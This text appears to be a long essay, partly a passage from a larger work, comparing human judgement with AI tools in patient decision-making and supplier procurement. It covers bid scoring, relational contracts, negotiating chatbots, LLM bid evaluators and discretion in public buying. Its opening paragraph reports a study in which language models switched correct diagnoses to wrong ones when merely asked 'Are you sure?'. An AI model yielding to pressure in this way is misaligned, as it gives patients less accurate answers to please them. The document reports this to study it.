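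A model may also follow the patient too readily. Di Palma and colleagues describe a test in which researchers asked ten language models "Are you sure?" after a diagnosis, without adding any information. The models became less accurate because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The test concerned diagnosis, so it is only suggestive about preferences. But patients who are still deciding often voice doubts that soon pass. A good doctor can tell a passing worry from a change of mind, or at least ask which it is. A model that treated every doubt as a new instruction would keep changing its recommendation while the patient was still deciding.

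If a patient has no fixed preference to discover, researchers can't compare clinicians and AI systems on accuracy alone. They could also check whether her choice stays the same when the options come in a different order, whether it fits the priorities she has stated, and whether she still endorses it a year later. They could use the same tests whether a doctor, a leaflet or a chatbot helped her choose.

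### Can an AI system ask what matters?

AI can ask patients what matters to them, at least in the literal sense that a printed questionnaire can, although people who defend the doctor's role sometimes deny this. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* notes that digital tools can already ask patients before a consultation which outcomes matter most to them. A language model can also ask follow-up questions in the patient's own language, at any hour.

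A more careful claim is that AI can't notice what a patient leaves unsaid. Doctors do notice some of this, but perhaps less than they think. In *On paper it was a surgical success*, specialists described 25 cases in which they had adapted treatment to a patient's life. In 72% of them, something the patient said had alerted the doctor, most often resistance to a proposed treatment. Medical facts played a part in 44% and non-verbal signs in only 12%. Most of these clues would have appeared in a transcript. However, the specialists were relying on memory, and a doctor may react to a patient's face without realising it.

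AI systems can give each patient more time than clinicians can. Most of the kidney transplant patients and relatives in the German interview study feared that AI would make care less personal, but some thought it might be more attentive than a hurried doctor. It is unclear whether patients would tell an AI system as much as they would tell a clinician. A man may find it easier to type that he is worried about impotence than to say so to a surgeon, but a diabetic patient who can't afford her insulin may not want that recorded in a hospital's computer.

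In the review of 67 studies, many AI systems predicted patients' preferences, but few helped patients think about their own priorities. The problem lies more in what developers have built so far than in what AI can do. Di Palma and colleagues argue that an inferred preference must never replace the patient's own account while she can give one. Asking her takes a minute, and even a system that guessed correctly nine times in ten would be a poor substitute.

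For now, the most defensible arrangement is for software to ask the questions before the appointment and pass on the answers in the patient's own words, so that the doctor can start from them and check that they still hold. This would not help if the doctor read the answers and ignored them, as some of the internists in Weiner's study did after asking the right question. Weiner's method would also be a good way to test the software. Researchers could present the actors' scripted cases to a chatbot without restricting its questions, and see whether it produced an error-free plan in more than 22% of the cases where the patient's circumstances complicated the treatment.

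## What does a supplier relationship add that a bid score misses?

A doctor can ask a patient what she wants, but a buyer learns much less by asking suppliers how they will behave in an emergency, because every bidder will promise to help. The buyer at the pump factory has to work out which suppliers would have reason to keep that promise, which depends partly on her own decision about next year's order.

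### How a bid score works

A weighted bid score reduces each bid to one number. The buyer chooses some criteria, gives each bid between 0 and 100 points on every criterion, and multiplies the points by weights that add up to 1:

$$\text{score} = w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + \dots + w_ns_n.$$

Suppose the factory gives price a weight of 50%, defects 30% and punctuality 20%. The current foundry charges $400,000 a year for the castings, and the new bidder charges $376,000, 6% less. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price and the others get points in proportion, so the foundry gets 94 for price. If both firms get 90 points for defects and 85 for punctuality, the new bidder wins with a weighted total of 94 to the foundry's 91.

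Scoring bids lets bidders know the rules in advance and lets losers check the sums. For something like office paper, the score probably misses very little. It works less well for soft factors, which Hatton (2023) calls soft criteria in *The Curious Case of Alternate Sourcing*. His examples include a supplier's commitment to the buyer, its ability to learn and its future potential. One interviewee told him that Honda had chosen suppliers mainly for a "good management attitude". A semiconductor firm told him it had picked suppliers for their potential and done very well as a result. Firms are more likely to tell such stories about suppliers who succeeded, so the stories are weak evidence that soft criteria lead to better results. They do show that some large companies take these criteria seriously.

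### Why not put it in the contract?

The factory could ask every bidder to commit in writing to weekend work in an emergency, which is a good solution for emergencies that somebody can describe in advance. But the contract would have to define an emergency, set a notice period for the foundry, and settle what happens if the foundry's furnace is down or another customer has an emergency on the same weekend. Each of these terms raises further cases. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what each side must do in every situation that could arise.

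A longer contract does not solve this by itself. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) mentions a 1,700-page agreement between General Motors and the car workers' union that still had important gaps, which informal understandings filled. The paper also points out that a court can enforce only terms that were written down beforehand and that an outsider can verify afterwards. The buyer and the foundry may both know that the foundry made a real effort, but neither could easily prove it to a judge.

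The classic study of what firms do about these gaps is Stewart Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). Macaulay, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Most larger companies printed detailed terms on the back of their order forms. One manufacturer's form had 24 paragraphs, including a ban on welding castings without its consent. But sellers often replied with their own forms, which contradicted the buyer's, and both sides filed the papers and went ahead. When a packaging company checked its orders from four different years, it found that in 60% to 75% of them it had no agreed terms with the customer, or no binding contract at all.

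The firms also tended to ignore the contract when something went wrong. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancellations expected to be able to cancel an order by paying the seller's main expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit. Of 12 purchasing agents, only five had ever been in a dispute where both sides had lawyers, and none had gone to trial. One explained that you telephone the other man and sort the problem out "if you ever want to do business again".

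Some of the businessmen thought that a carefully planned contract could do harm. They said it signals distrust, and the other side then does only what the contract requires. A foundry with a clause about emergencies might run its furnace only on the weekends the clause covers. Others worried about being held to the exact terms themselves.

Macaulay warned that his sample might be badly biased, since nearly all of the companies had plants in Wisconsin and many made machinery. His findings also leave a role for contracts. Firms planned carefully when a failure would be very costly or the work was complex and long-lasting, and they were more willing to sue once a relationship was over.

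Later evidence from the Netherlands suggests that extra planning and contracting prevent fewer problems than managers believe. In *Five counterintuitive findings in IT-purchasing*, Snijders and Tazelaar (2005) studied 2,236 purchases of computer products and services, and buyers reported problems in more than half of them. Purchases with more planning had more problems, but that comparison is misleading because firms plan more when a purchase is risky. After adjusting for this, they still concluded that large investments in planning and contracting did not help prevent problems. Their adjustment depends on statistical assumptions that are hard to check, and the typical purchase cost only about 20,000 to 25,000 euros, so I wouldn't apply the result to a much larger purchase such as a power station.

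### When buyers negotiate instead

A buyer who expects the plans to change can negotiate with one chosen supplier instead of holding an auction. Public authorities often can't do this, because an international agreement on government procurement requires open competitive tendering for orders above certain values. Private buyers can choose either method, so their choices are evidence of when buyers prefer negotiation.

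Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, examined private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Buyers had negotiated almost half of them. The analysis suggests auctions may perform poorly when a project is complex, the contract is incomplete and few bidders are available. Auctions also discourage buyers and builders from talking before the design is final, so a buyer may not learn from a builder that a cheaper foundation would be enough.

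These data show when buyers preferred to negotiate, but they don't measure how much better the buildings turned out. The buyers were spending private money and could have held auctions, so it is reasonable to think that many saw a disadvantage in auctions, though some may have negotiated out of habit or because they liked a particular builder.

By this standard, the pump factory's castings are a borderline case. They are easy to specify, and at least two firms can make them, but the factory can't specify the help it will need when something unexpected happens.

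### What keeps an unwritten promise

The foundry's promise to help is a relational contract, so no court will enforce it. It lasts only as long as the foundry does better by keeping it than by breaking it.

Suppose another firm fails to deliver and a factory needs an extra batch of castings from its foundry by Monday. The batch is worth 200,000 dollars to the factory because production stops without it, but any other customer would pay the normal price of 20,000. In the model by Baker and colleagues, a buyer and seller with no understanding between them would haggle and split the difference, for a price of 110,000. This foundry has an unwritten promise to charge the factory the normal price, and has always kept it. It would gain 90,000 dollars by breaking the promise and haggling.

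Against this it must set the loss of future business. Suppose the factory's custom is worth 20,000 a year more to the foundry than the work it would do instead, and the factory will drop any supplier that exploits an emergency. Let $d$ be the discount factor, the value today of one dollar due next year. If $V$ is the yearly value of the relationship, the future is worth $dV + d^2V + d^3V + \dots$, which adds up to $\frac{d}{1-d}V$. The foundry keeps its promise if the one-off gain $G$ from breaking it is no larger than this:

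$$G \le \frac{d}{1-d}\,V.$$

With $d = 0.9$, the future is worth nine times 20,000, or 180,000. That is twice the 90,000 the foundry could gain by haggling, so it runs the furnace all weekend and charges the normal price.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, shows that the discount factor can also allow for the chance that the two sides stop dealing with each other. If the yearly interest rate is $s$ and the chance that the relationship ends is $q$, then

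$$d = \frac{1-q}{1+s}.$$

An interest rate of 5% and a 94.5% chance of renewal give the 0.9 in the example.

Suppose the factory's head office starts putting every contract out to tender each year and awarding it to the highest-scoring bid. The foundry's chance of renewal falls by half, to about 47%, and $d$ falls to 0.45. Future business is then worth only 0.82 times 20,000, or about 16,400, so the foundry does better by asking for 110,000 in the next emergency. The new system has removed the foundry's incentive to ask for less, which the bid score does not measure.

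A much smaller change would have been enough, because the promise fails once future business is worth less than 90,000. That happens when the chance of renewal drops below about 86%, which a buyer could cause just by hinting that the contract might go elsewhere next year.

Even the figure of 16,400 is generous, because it depends on the factory still being able to drop a foundry that breaks its word. If the score alone decides renewal and leaves out conduct in emergencies, the foundry's chance of renewal is the same whether it helps or not, so it has nothing to lose by haggling.

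The buyer also needs to know whether the promise is worth its price. Staying with the foundry costs the factory 24,000 a year more than the cheaper bid. If the factory has two emergencies in five years and the promise saves it 90,000 each time, the promise is worth an average of 36,000 a year, so she should stay. With only one emergency, it is worth 18,000 a year, and she should switch even though the foundry would keep its word. She can't tell from five years of records which rate is right.

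Once the yearly tender is in place, the foundry stops helping, so the buyer would be paying 24,000 a year for nothing and the cheaper bid becomes the better one. Anyone who later checks the records will find that the old supplier was no more helpful than its rivals, and may conclude that the score was right from the start.

The higher price also helps sustain the promise. If the buyer used the rival's bid to get 24,000 off the foundry's price, she would wipe out the 20,000 a year that makes her business worth keeping. She would pay less, but she would see no sign that she had lost anything until the next emergency.

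Baker and colleagues derive a more general condition, because the buyer can break promises too. Let $b$ be the payment that the two sides have agreed on for a given outcome, $Q$ the value of the goods to the buyer and $P$ their value elsewhere, so that $\frac{1}{2}(Q+P)$ is the price they would reach by haggling. The relational contract can last if

$$\max\left[b-\tfrac{1}{2}(Q+P)\right]-\min\left[b-\tfrac{1}{2}(Q+P)\right]\le\frac{1}{r}\left(S_R-S_F\right).$$

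The first term on the left is the buyer's greatest temptation to haggle, which comes when the agreed payment is furthest above the haggled price. Subtracting the second term adds the seller's greatest temptation, which comes when the payment is furthest below that price. On the right, $S_R$ is the relationship's total yearly value to the two firms, $S_F$ is the most they could get each year without it, and $r$ is the interest rate (dividing by $r$ is the same as multiplying by $\frac{d}{1-d}$). How the firms share the gains doesn't affect the condition, because a fixed payment can move money between them.

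A better alternative can therefore undermine a good relationship. If an online marketplace made it easy for the factory and the foundry to find other partners, $S_F$ would rise and each would have less to lose if the relationship ended. Baker and colleagues show that even a mediocre market can weaken agreements inside a firm in this way.

This is all theory, and it rests on the strong assumptions that both sides see exactly what happened and that neither ever forgives a broken promise. Real firms forgive many broken promises, and they also misunderstand each other. Gibbons describes a dispute at the investment bank First Boston, where the new owners thought they had promised to pay for results and the bankers thought they had been promised the same bonuses as their rivals. Similarly, a factory may see a foundry's weekend work as part of the deal, while the foundry thinks it has done the factory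 two favours.

### When ties become too close

Loyalty can backfire if the foundry is certain of renewal however it behaves, because it again has nothing to lose by exploiting an emergency. The buyer needs to be loyal to a supplier that keeps its promises but able to leave one that doesn't. According to Macaulay, even a giant company can become tied to a small supplier once production of an essential part begins, because there may be no time to find another. Some of the buyers he describes ordered the same item from two or more suppliers, which limits the damage if one fails and keeps the threat to leave believable.

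The sociologist Brian Uzzi found that close ties benefited dressmaking firms in New York in the 1990s, but only up to a point. Manufacturers and contractors with close ties trusted each other, shared detailed information that they would not have given a stranger, and solved production problems together. But a firm that dealt almost entirely with a few close partners heard little about new methods or customers elsewhere, and was in serious trouble if an important partner closed or moved production abroad. Firms seemed to do best with a mixture of close and more distant partners.

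Lindgreen, Vanhamme and colleagues (2013) surveyed American purchasing managers at 202 organisations for *Go Configure*, and also found that organisations combining several kinds of close supplier relationship generally performed better than the rest. Organisations of all kinds kept closer ties with suppliers of direct inputs, which end up in the product, and bought indirect inputs such as stationery more on price. The response rate was only 6%, and one person in each organisation rated its performance against expectations. The link with performance may also arise because successful companies have more time for their suppliers. But the division between direct and indirect inputs makes sense, since a late delivery of stationery rarely stops production.

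### Software that negotiates with suppliers

Some companies now let software negotiate with suppliers as well as score their bids. Walmart began with suppliers of goods and services that it uses but does not resell, such as shopping trolleys and vehicle services. A chatbot made offers on price and payment terms, within limits Walmart had set, to suppliers that its buyers had little time to deal with individually. Purchases like these may involve hardly any relationship to damage, and a small supplier may prefer a chatbot to no negotiation at all.

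Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, tested how such a chatbot should behave. They ran two laboratory experiments with business students and one online with professional negotiators. The participants played the supplier, and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be competitive in some negotiations and collaborative in others.

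The competitive chatbot got a larger discount and better payment terms, and finished sooner. But suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were happier with the outcome and were more willing to deal with it again. They also tended to copy the competitive chatbot, becoming more insistent and intimidating.

A purchasing department that judges the software by its discounts would choose the competitive version, which could be an expensive mistake for the pump factory. If the chatbot talks the foundry down by 3%, or 12,000 a year, the relationship is worth 8,000 a year to the foundry instead of 20,000. Even if $d$ stays at 0.9, the future is then worth only 72,000, less than the 90,000 the foundry could gain in an emergency. The saving of 12,000 a year would appear in the factory's accounts, but the loss of the promise, which had been worth 36,000, would not. Any resentment at the chatbot's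 manner would make matters worse.

The experiments ended with the negotiation, before any buyer had to ask the supplier for a favour, so they can't show whether this happens in practice. Herold and colleagues also compared non-critical items with bottleneck items, which are hard to get from anyone else. They found no significant difference, and suggest that chatbots can be effective in various settings. That seems too optimistic for bottleneck items. Tough bargaining may lower the price of a bottleneck item just as it does for a trolley, but the buyer has far more to lose if the supplier stops being helpful. A fairer test would add a second round in which the buyer's factory has an emergency and the supplier decides what to charge.

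### Which soft factors can a buyer score?

The yearly tender undermined the foundry's promise because renewal no longer depended on how the foundry behaved. A score that rewarded past help could make renewal depend on behaviour again. Some industrial buyers in Macaulay's study sent "report cards" to their suppliers' top managers, and a supplier with too many poor grades would put pressure on its staff. If helping in an emergency earned the foundry enough points to keep its chance of renewal above 86%, it would still have reason to keep its promise, even with a tender every year.

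Help in past emergencies is a good candidate for such a score. The factory can log what it asked for, what the supplier did and what the supplier charged, and a supplier can't easily fake a weekend's production. The main difficulty is how to score newcomers. Suppose the factory gives this criterion a weight of 10% and shrinks the other weights in proportion. The foundry gets 100 points for its two weekends. The new bidder, which has never had the chance to help this factory, wins if it gets more than 73 points for help and loses if it gets fewer. Whoever decides how to score a bidder with no record therefore in effect chooses the supplier. References from the bidder's other customers would be a better basis for that score than a guess.

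Speed of repair is easier to measure because repairs are more frequent, but it is also easier to manipulate. A supplier scored on the hours between complaint and repair can do a quick patch and close the case. In one of Gibbons's examples of this problem, Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits on the repairs customers authorised, and the mechanics persuaded customers to pay for unnecessary work.

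He also shows how far such a measure deserves to be trusted. Suppose a supplier can put effort $a_1$ into sound repairs and effort $a_2$ into closing cases quickly. The true benefit to the buyer is $f_1a_1 + f_2a_2$, and the measure records $g_1a_1 + g_2a_2$. Under simple assumptions about the cost of effort, the best strength for the reward is

$$b^* = \frac{f_1g_1+f_2g_2}{g_1^2+g_2^2}.$$

If only sound repairs benefit the buyer ($f_1=1$, $f_2=0$) and the measure records only sound repairs ($g_1=1$, $g_2=0$), the reward should be at full strength (1). If quick closures raise the measure as much as sound repairs ($g_2=1$), the reward should be half as strong. If they raise it three times as much ($g_2=3$), the reward should be a tenth as strong. The buyer could improve the measure by counting a repair only if the part is still working three months later.

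Gibbons cites a further result by Baker, that a measure can be closely correlated with what the buyer wants and still be a bad thing to reward. This matters for any model trained on past purchases. Such a model might find, for example, that suppliers who answer emails within an hour are also the ones who help in a crisis. That may be true as long as fast replies earn no points. Once suppliers learn that fast replies win contracts, they will set up automatic ones, and the pattern will disappear.

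Goodwill is the factor that scoring distorts most. An unrequested favour is evidence of goodwill because the supplier had no immediate reason to do it. If favours earn points, suppliers will do small, visible ones just before the tender, and the buyer can no longer tell which firm would help without that incentive. Counting accepted design changes would similarly distort a measure of willingness to adapt, since a supplier could raise the count by proposing trivial changes and then agreeing to them.

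Some firms base part of the reward for contributions like these on someone's judgement. Gibbons describes Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer that pays its workers by the piece, but about half their income is a bonus based on a supervisor's view of their cooperation, dependability and ideas. The piece rate reduces how much the workers have to take on trust, and the bonus gives them a reason to care about work that the piece rate doesn't count. A factory could treat its suppliers the same way, scoring price, defects and logged emergencies and using some discretion over the rest, provided its buyers can judge a supplier's dependability without being swayed by how much they like the supplier.

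## Do buyers make better purchases when they may use their own judgement?

In experiments that Snijders and Tazelaar ran alongside their survey of Dutch computer purchases, 78% of purchasing managers agreed that experienced buyers get better over the years at recognising which purchases will cause problems. The experiments also tested whether this belief was correct.

### Managers, students and a formula

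The test material came from the survey, in which the manager responsible for each purchase had described the product, the supplier and the contract. The manager had also rated nine kinds of problem, such as late delivery or unclear documentation, from 1 (none) to 5 (huge), so the researchers knew how every purchase had turned out.

In *Electronic decision support for procurement management* (2003), Snijders, Tazelaar and Batenburg gave purchasing managers and first-year students short written descriptions of real purchases and asked how likely each purchase was to run into problems. A simple statistical formula, which the researchers tested on purchases they had not used to build it, made more accurate predictions than either group. The experienced managers did no better than the students.

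Tazelaar and Snijders found this surprising enough to run a new series of experiments, which they describe in *The myth of purchasing professionals' expertise* (2004). The experiments reproduced the first results, and this time managers with more experience made worse predictions than those with less. *Maybe We Should Leave That Up to the Computer* (Heingartner, 2006), a New York Times article on the research, reports one possible explanation, that some managers develop bad habits and never get the feedback that would correct them. Like a judge who jails a defendant, a buyer who rejects a software firm never sees how it would have done. She may also be working on something else by the time the chosen firm's help desk proves slow.

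Laura Empson, who studied management at Oxford, told Heingartner that she had never seen evidence of such a decline. In a later experiment, reported in *Operational risk assessments by supply chain professionals* (2013), Tazelaar and Snijders had 234 professionals judge the risk in two series of real purchases. Specialists were more certain of their assessments, and people with broad experience relied more on intuition, but neither group was more accurate overall. The evidence that experience fails to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

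The survey suggests one reason for the managers' poor results. Snijders and Tazelaar asked managers and laypeople to divide 100 points among 14 features of a purchase, according to how well each predicts success or failure. Both groups gave contract planning a lot of weight, although the heavily planned purchases in the survey tended to be the risky ones. A manager who takes heavy planning as a sign of safety will be too optimistic about those purchases.

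Managers also expected the wrong problems. Budget overruns were the least common of the nine problems, affecting 19% of purchases, although the trade press and the experts worried most about them and about new products that would not work with old ones. Slow service and incomplete or slow products each affected 31%.

*Heuristics and Biases in the Intuitive Projection of Retail Sales*, an older study by Cox and Summers, found that experienced retail buyers made a different mistake. An unusually good sales figure is usually due partly to luck, so the next one tends to be closer to the average. The buyers did not allow enough for this, and a simple model that did projected sales more accurately. The buyer at the pump factory could make the same mistake if she expects the foundry to be as helpful every year as it was in its best year.

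### What the vignettes left out

The participants in the Dutch experiments had no relationship with the suppliers they judged. They could not call a former customer or visit the supplier's office, and every fact in a vignette came from a survey that the researchers had already turned into data. Like Meehl's comparisons, the experiments tested who was better at combining the facts in a file, not whether a buyer who has dealt with a foundry for ten years knows something that isn't in any file.

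The formula also predicted only whether a purchase would cause problems, but a sensible manager might accept a high risk of unclear documentation to get much better software. A vignette could not include the supplier's reaction to winning or losing the order.

Max Bazerman, a professor at Harvard Business School, objected more broadly in Heingartner's article that most professional decisions are too unusual for anyone to have a database of them, though he accepted that models do well at repetitive decisions such as credit card applications. He was just as sceptical of intuition, and suggested that the alternative is sometimes to think more clearly. The pump factory could do this without a model, for example by writing down what its two emergencies would have cost with an ordinary supplier.

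The best predictions in the 2004 experiments came from combining the formula with the prediction of the "average expert". Tazelaar and Snijders suggest that the formula captures steady trends while experts notice how several factors combine. For instance, buying from a small supplier may be safe for standard printers but risky for custom software, and a formula that just adds up risk factors would miss this. Averaging also cancels out much of the inconsistency of individual managers. The result supports asking several buyers for their predictions, but gives little support to letting one of them override the formula.

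Giving buyers more rules may not prevent problems with their purchases. Snijders and Tazelaar asked firms whether they had rules on seven aspects of purchasing, such as which departments must take part and what kind of contract to use. After allowing for differences between the purchases, they found that firms with more rules put more work into planning and contracts but had just as many problems. They note that rules can still be useful in other ways, such as saving staff from having to consult a supervisor.

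### Language models as bid evaluators

Unlike the Dutch formula, a language model can read a whole proposal, including a bidder's claims about its experience, its methods and how it would work with the buyer. McKinley, Dohmen and Castillo tested how well such models score bids in a 2026 study for the *Journal of Business Logistics*, which Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers* summarises. They had OpenAI's o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1 score 123 proposals for 31 IT projects that the State of Ohio put out to tender in 2023 and 2024, then compared the models' scores with those of experienced procurement professionals.

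The models agreed fairly well with the professionals on compliance, such as whether a bidder had the required certificates and had sent the required documents, and these scores changed little when the models repeated the task. Their scores were much less stable on what set bidders apart, including past experience, plans for carrying out the work and claims of innovation. The same model could give the same proposal a noticeably different score when run again with the same instructions.

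This happens because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, and a small difference early in its reasoning can lead to a different mark. Suppose the two best bidders deserve 82 and 80 points, and a model's scores typically vary by 5 points from run to run. The second bidder will then win a large share of single runs by luck. A buyer could run the model 25 times and average the scores, which would cut the typical variation to 1 point. But averaging won't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, such as overrating confident prose.

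Supply Chain Now suggests that AI should check minimum requirements and people should judge what distinguishes the bidders. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), a field experiment on screening new inventions and projects, recommends a similar division between objective and subjective criteria. Dividing the work this way is a reasonable precaution while the scores are so unstable. But calling a criterion subjective doesn't show that people judge it well, and the example of the Dutch managers gives some reason to doubt that they do.

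The Ohio study can't answer this question because agreement with human scores does not measure how a contract turned out. Suppose the professionals admire a bidder's plan, a model gives it a low mark, and the project finishes a year late. The model's low mark was more accurate, but the comparison counts it as a disagreement. A better test would record the projects' delays, extra costs and complaints, though it would cover only the winning bids.

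When researchers know the truth, they can find that a model's ratings are more accurate than people's. IZA's *AI as the evaluator* describes a controlled experiment in which people and a language model rated workers from the same imperfect but objective signals of performance. The model's ratings were substantially more accurate and showed none of the human tendency to be lenient. This result may not carry over to bids, because a claim about innovation in a sales proposal is a much vaguer signal. But it shows that human error can cause a gap between human and AI scores.

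Supply Chain Now also proposes treating unstable scores as a sign that a proposal needs human review. This works only if people judge the unstable cases better than the model does, which human scores alone can't show. *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (2026) found material variation between runs even on simple evaluation tasks, so instability doesn't always mean that a case is subtle. All three models in the Ohio study date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may score more steadily. A division of labour based on instability would then need another justification.

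### Discretion in government purchasing

Public purchasing provides better evidence than experiments with written cases, which can't show what buyers do when they have real power and their choices have consequences. The law often gives officials more discretion, or permission to depart from a rule, below a certain contract value, so researchers can compare contracts above and below that value.

*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compares public works contracts in Italy just above and just below a value limit. Above the limit, officials had to hold an auction open to any qualified firm. Below it, they could more easily use a restricted auction and choose which firms to invite. If the limit were 300,000 euros, a road repair worth 299,000 would be practically the same job as one worth 301,000, so any sudden difference in results at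 the limit would probably be due to the difference in procedure. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

Discretion made it more likely that the same firm would win repeatedly. The outcomes that the researchers could measure were no worse, and may have been better, even though repeat wins might look like favouritism. The pattern held after accounting for regional differences in corruption and court efficiency. It fits the idea that officials invited builders back because they had done good work, and that builders did good work partly to be invited again.

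Ferenc Szucs found the opposite in Hungary, where discretion led to higher prices and less productive contractors, and benefited firms with connections to the central government. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024) examines a reform that let officials avoid open auctions for contracts below a certain expected value. Officials estimated that value themselves, and suspiciously many estimates fell just below the limit. Simply comparing contracts on either side of the limit would therefore be unreliable, because officials had deliberately moved some contracts below it. Szucs also used the timing of the reform to separate the effect of the new procedure from the effect of who chose to use it.

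The third study, *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021), randomly varied how much freedom buyers had. The experiment, run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, covered 600 procurement officers in 26 districts who bought ordinary goods such as office supplies. Normally an officer needed approval from a government auditor, who could delay a purchase by asking for more documents. One group of officers received more cash to spend without prior approval, and the auditors had to work from a fixed list of documents. A second group could earn bonuses for good performance, and a third got both.

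Giving buyers more freedom, without bonuses, lowered prices by about 9% with no loss of quality. The benefit was larger where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, presumably because suppliers charge more when they expect to be paid late. Bonuses had little effect on average and lowered prices only where the auditor did not cause delays, since buyers have little reason to look for a better price if they can't get the purchase approved.

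### Why the results differ

These studies use "discretion" to mean different powers. Italian and Hungarian officials could choose whom to invite, so they could exclude a builder who had left a school half-finished, but they could also invite only the mayor's friends. The officers in Punjab gained freedom from a slow supervisor and bought goods whose price and quality are easy to compare. Their success is good evidence for removing a bottleneck, but little evidence of whether they could judge soft factors such as a supplier's goodwill.

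Whether discretion saves money also depends on how many officials are corrupt. Suppose that discretion lets an honest official save 6% on a contract by inviting only builders who finish on time, and lets a dishonest one add 15% by inviting only friends. If all contracts are the same size, discretion saves money overall only when more than five in seven officials are honest. With 80% honest officials, the government saves 1.8%, and with 60% it loses 2.4%. The same reform can therefore help in one country and do harm in another, even if honest and dishonest officials each behave the same way in both.

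But the auditors in Punjab were also officials who could misuse their power. Taking a decision away from a buyer gives it to somebody else, who may be slower, less informed or just as corrupt. Bandiera and her colleagues concluded that a government has to consider the incentives of both buyers and auditors.

Public bodies can waste more money through incompetence than through corruption. In an earlier study, *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (2009), Bandiera, Prat and Valletti compared what Italian public bodies paid for equivalent goods. They attributed 83% of the waste to causes that did not benefit the officials, such as a lack of skill or of any reason to look for a lower price. Rules against favouritism do not reduce this waste, and may add to it if they make buying more complicated.

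In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) measured the competence of American federal offices partly by surveying their employees. They estimated that an office one standard deviation above the average in competence has 29% lower cost overruns and 23% fewer days of delay. Discretion is probably more useful to such an office because its staff have better judgement.

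A second Italian study shows that the effects of discretion can differ between purchasing offices even within one country. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2021) examined town and city building works from 2009 to 2013, a period in which a reform gave officials more discretion. The share of contracts going to politically connected firms rose, and the winning firms were less productive than before. Lower-quality purchasing offices accounted for most of this. A government could reasonably give its better offices more freedom, but it would need a way to identify them that the offices could not manipulate.

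Honest officials can also fail to use the freedom they have. *Research*, a Rotterdam School of Management article about Erik van Raaij's work, describes purchasing professionals in public health care who chose a cheaper medical device even though patients might get poorer treatment. A low price is easier to defend to an auditor than a better result for patients some years later. Buyers in this position may need protection from criticism, or a score that gives long-term results a fixed weight, more than they need extra discretion.

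### What a public buyer may take into account

If the pump factory were a public body, its buyer could not prefer the foundry simply because she trusted it. Procurement law in many countries requires public buyers to publish their award criteria in advance and apply only those. The European Union's 2014 directive, which covers contracts above certain values, requires criteria to concern the subject of the contract and forbids any that give the buyer "unrestricted freedom of choice". Buyers must normally also publish the weight of each criterion, or the criteria's order of importance if exact weights are impossible.

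In the leading case, the Greek city of Alexandroupolis sought a firm to carry out a planning project. The tender notice listed the criteria in order of priority: the bidders' experience, their staff and equipment, and their ability to finish on time. During the evaluation, the committee weighted these at 60%, 20% and 20% and set the scoring rules for each. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against this in *Lianakis* in 2008 because bidders had not known the weights when they wrote their offers. The criteria also concerned whether the firms were capable of doing the work, which a buyer should check separately, before comparing the offers.

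The rule against unstated criteria is sensible because bidders can't respond to a preference they don't know about, and a judge reviewing the award can't tell honest trust from favouritism if "trust" was never listed. But the rule leaves public buyers few ways to reward past help. The 2014 directive softened the second part of the *Lianakis* ruling, so buyers may now score the quality of the staff who will do the work if it significantly affects the result. They may also exclude a bidder whose serious failures on an earlier public contract led to early termination, damages or a similar penalty. Even so, a foundry that had worked through two weekends for a public factory could expect little credit for it in the next tender.

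American federal law gives buyers more freedom to consider a supplier's past conduct. Steven Kelman, a Harvard professor, argued in *Procurement and Public Management* (1990) that rules meant to prevent favouritism stopped agencies from using what they knew about their computer suppliers. As head of federal procurement policy in the 1990s, he encouraged agencies to consider past performance when choosing suppliers. Agencies must still tell bidders which factors they will consider and how important each one is.

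An agency must not rate a bidder with no record favourably or unfavourably on past performance. This rule is fair in principle, but it doesn't solve the previous section's problem of how many points to give a newcomer. An agency can avoid choosing a number by describing past performance in words, but its officials then have to use their judgement to compare the descriptions.

A soft factor can therefore be lawful if the buyer describes it in advance and links it to the contract. A public factory could ask bidders how they would deliver an emergency batch within three days, publish a weight for the answer, and make the winner's plan part of the contract. Like any contract term, the plan would cover only emergencies that the factory can foresee, so it can't fully replace an unwritten promise.

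These rules also affect the use of language models. A model that reads a whole proposal may respond to features outside the published criteria, such as polished writing. A losing bidder could object to this, and would have a further argument if a second run of the same model ranked its bid first. Before relying on such a model, a public buyer would need to check that its scores follow the published criteria and that repeated runs produce the same winner.

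### Albania's AI minister

The strongest case for removing discretion comes from countries where the public expects officials to abuse it. Procurement has long been a source of scandals in Albania, which hopes to join the European Union by 2030. In September 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain official documents online. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, which would become "100%" free of corruption.

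The argument for such a system is that software, unlike an official, cannot take a bribe, fear a powerful businessman or owe a relative a favour. If most of the harm in a country comes from favouritism, replacing the official's choice with a fixed procedure could do more good than any loss of local knowledge does harm. Szucs's findings from Hungary give this argument some support.

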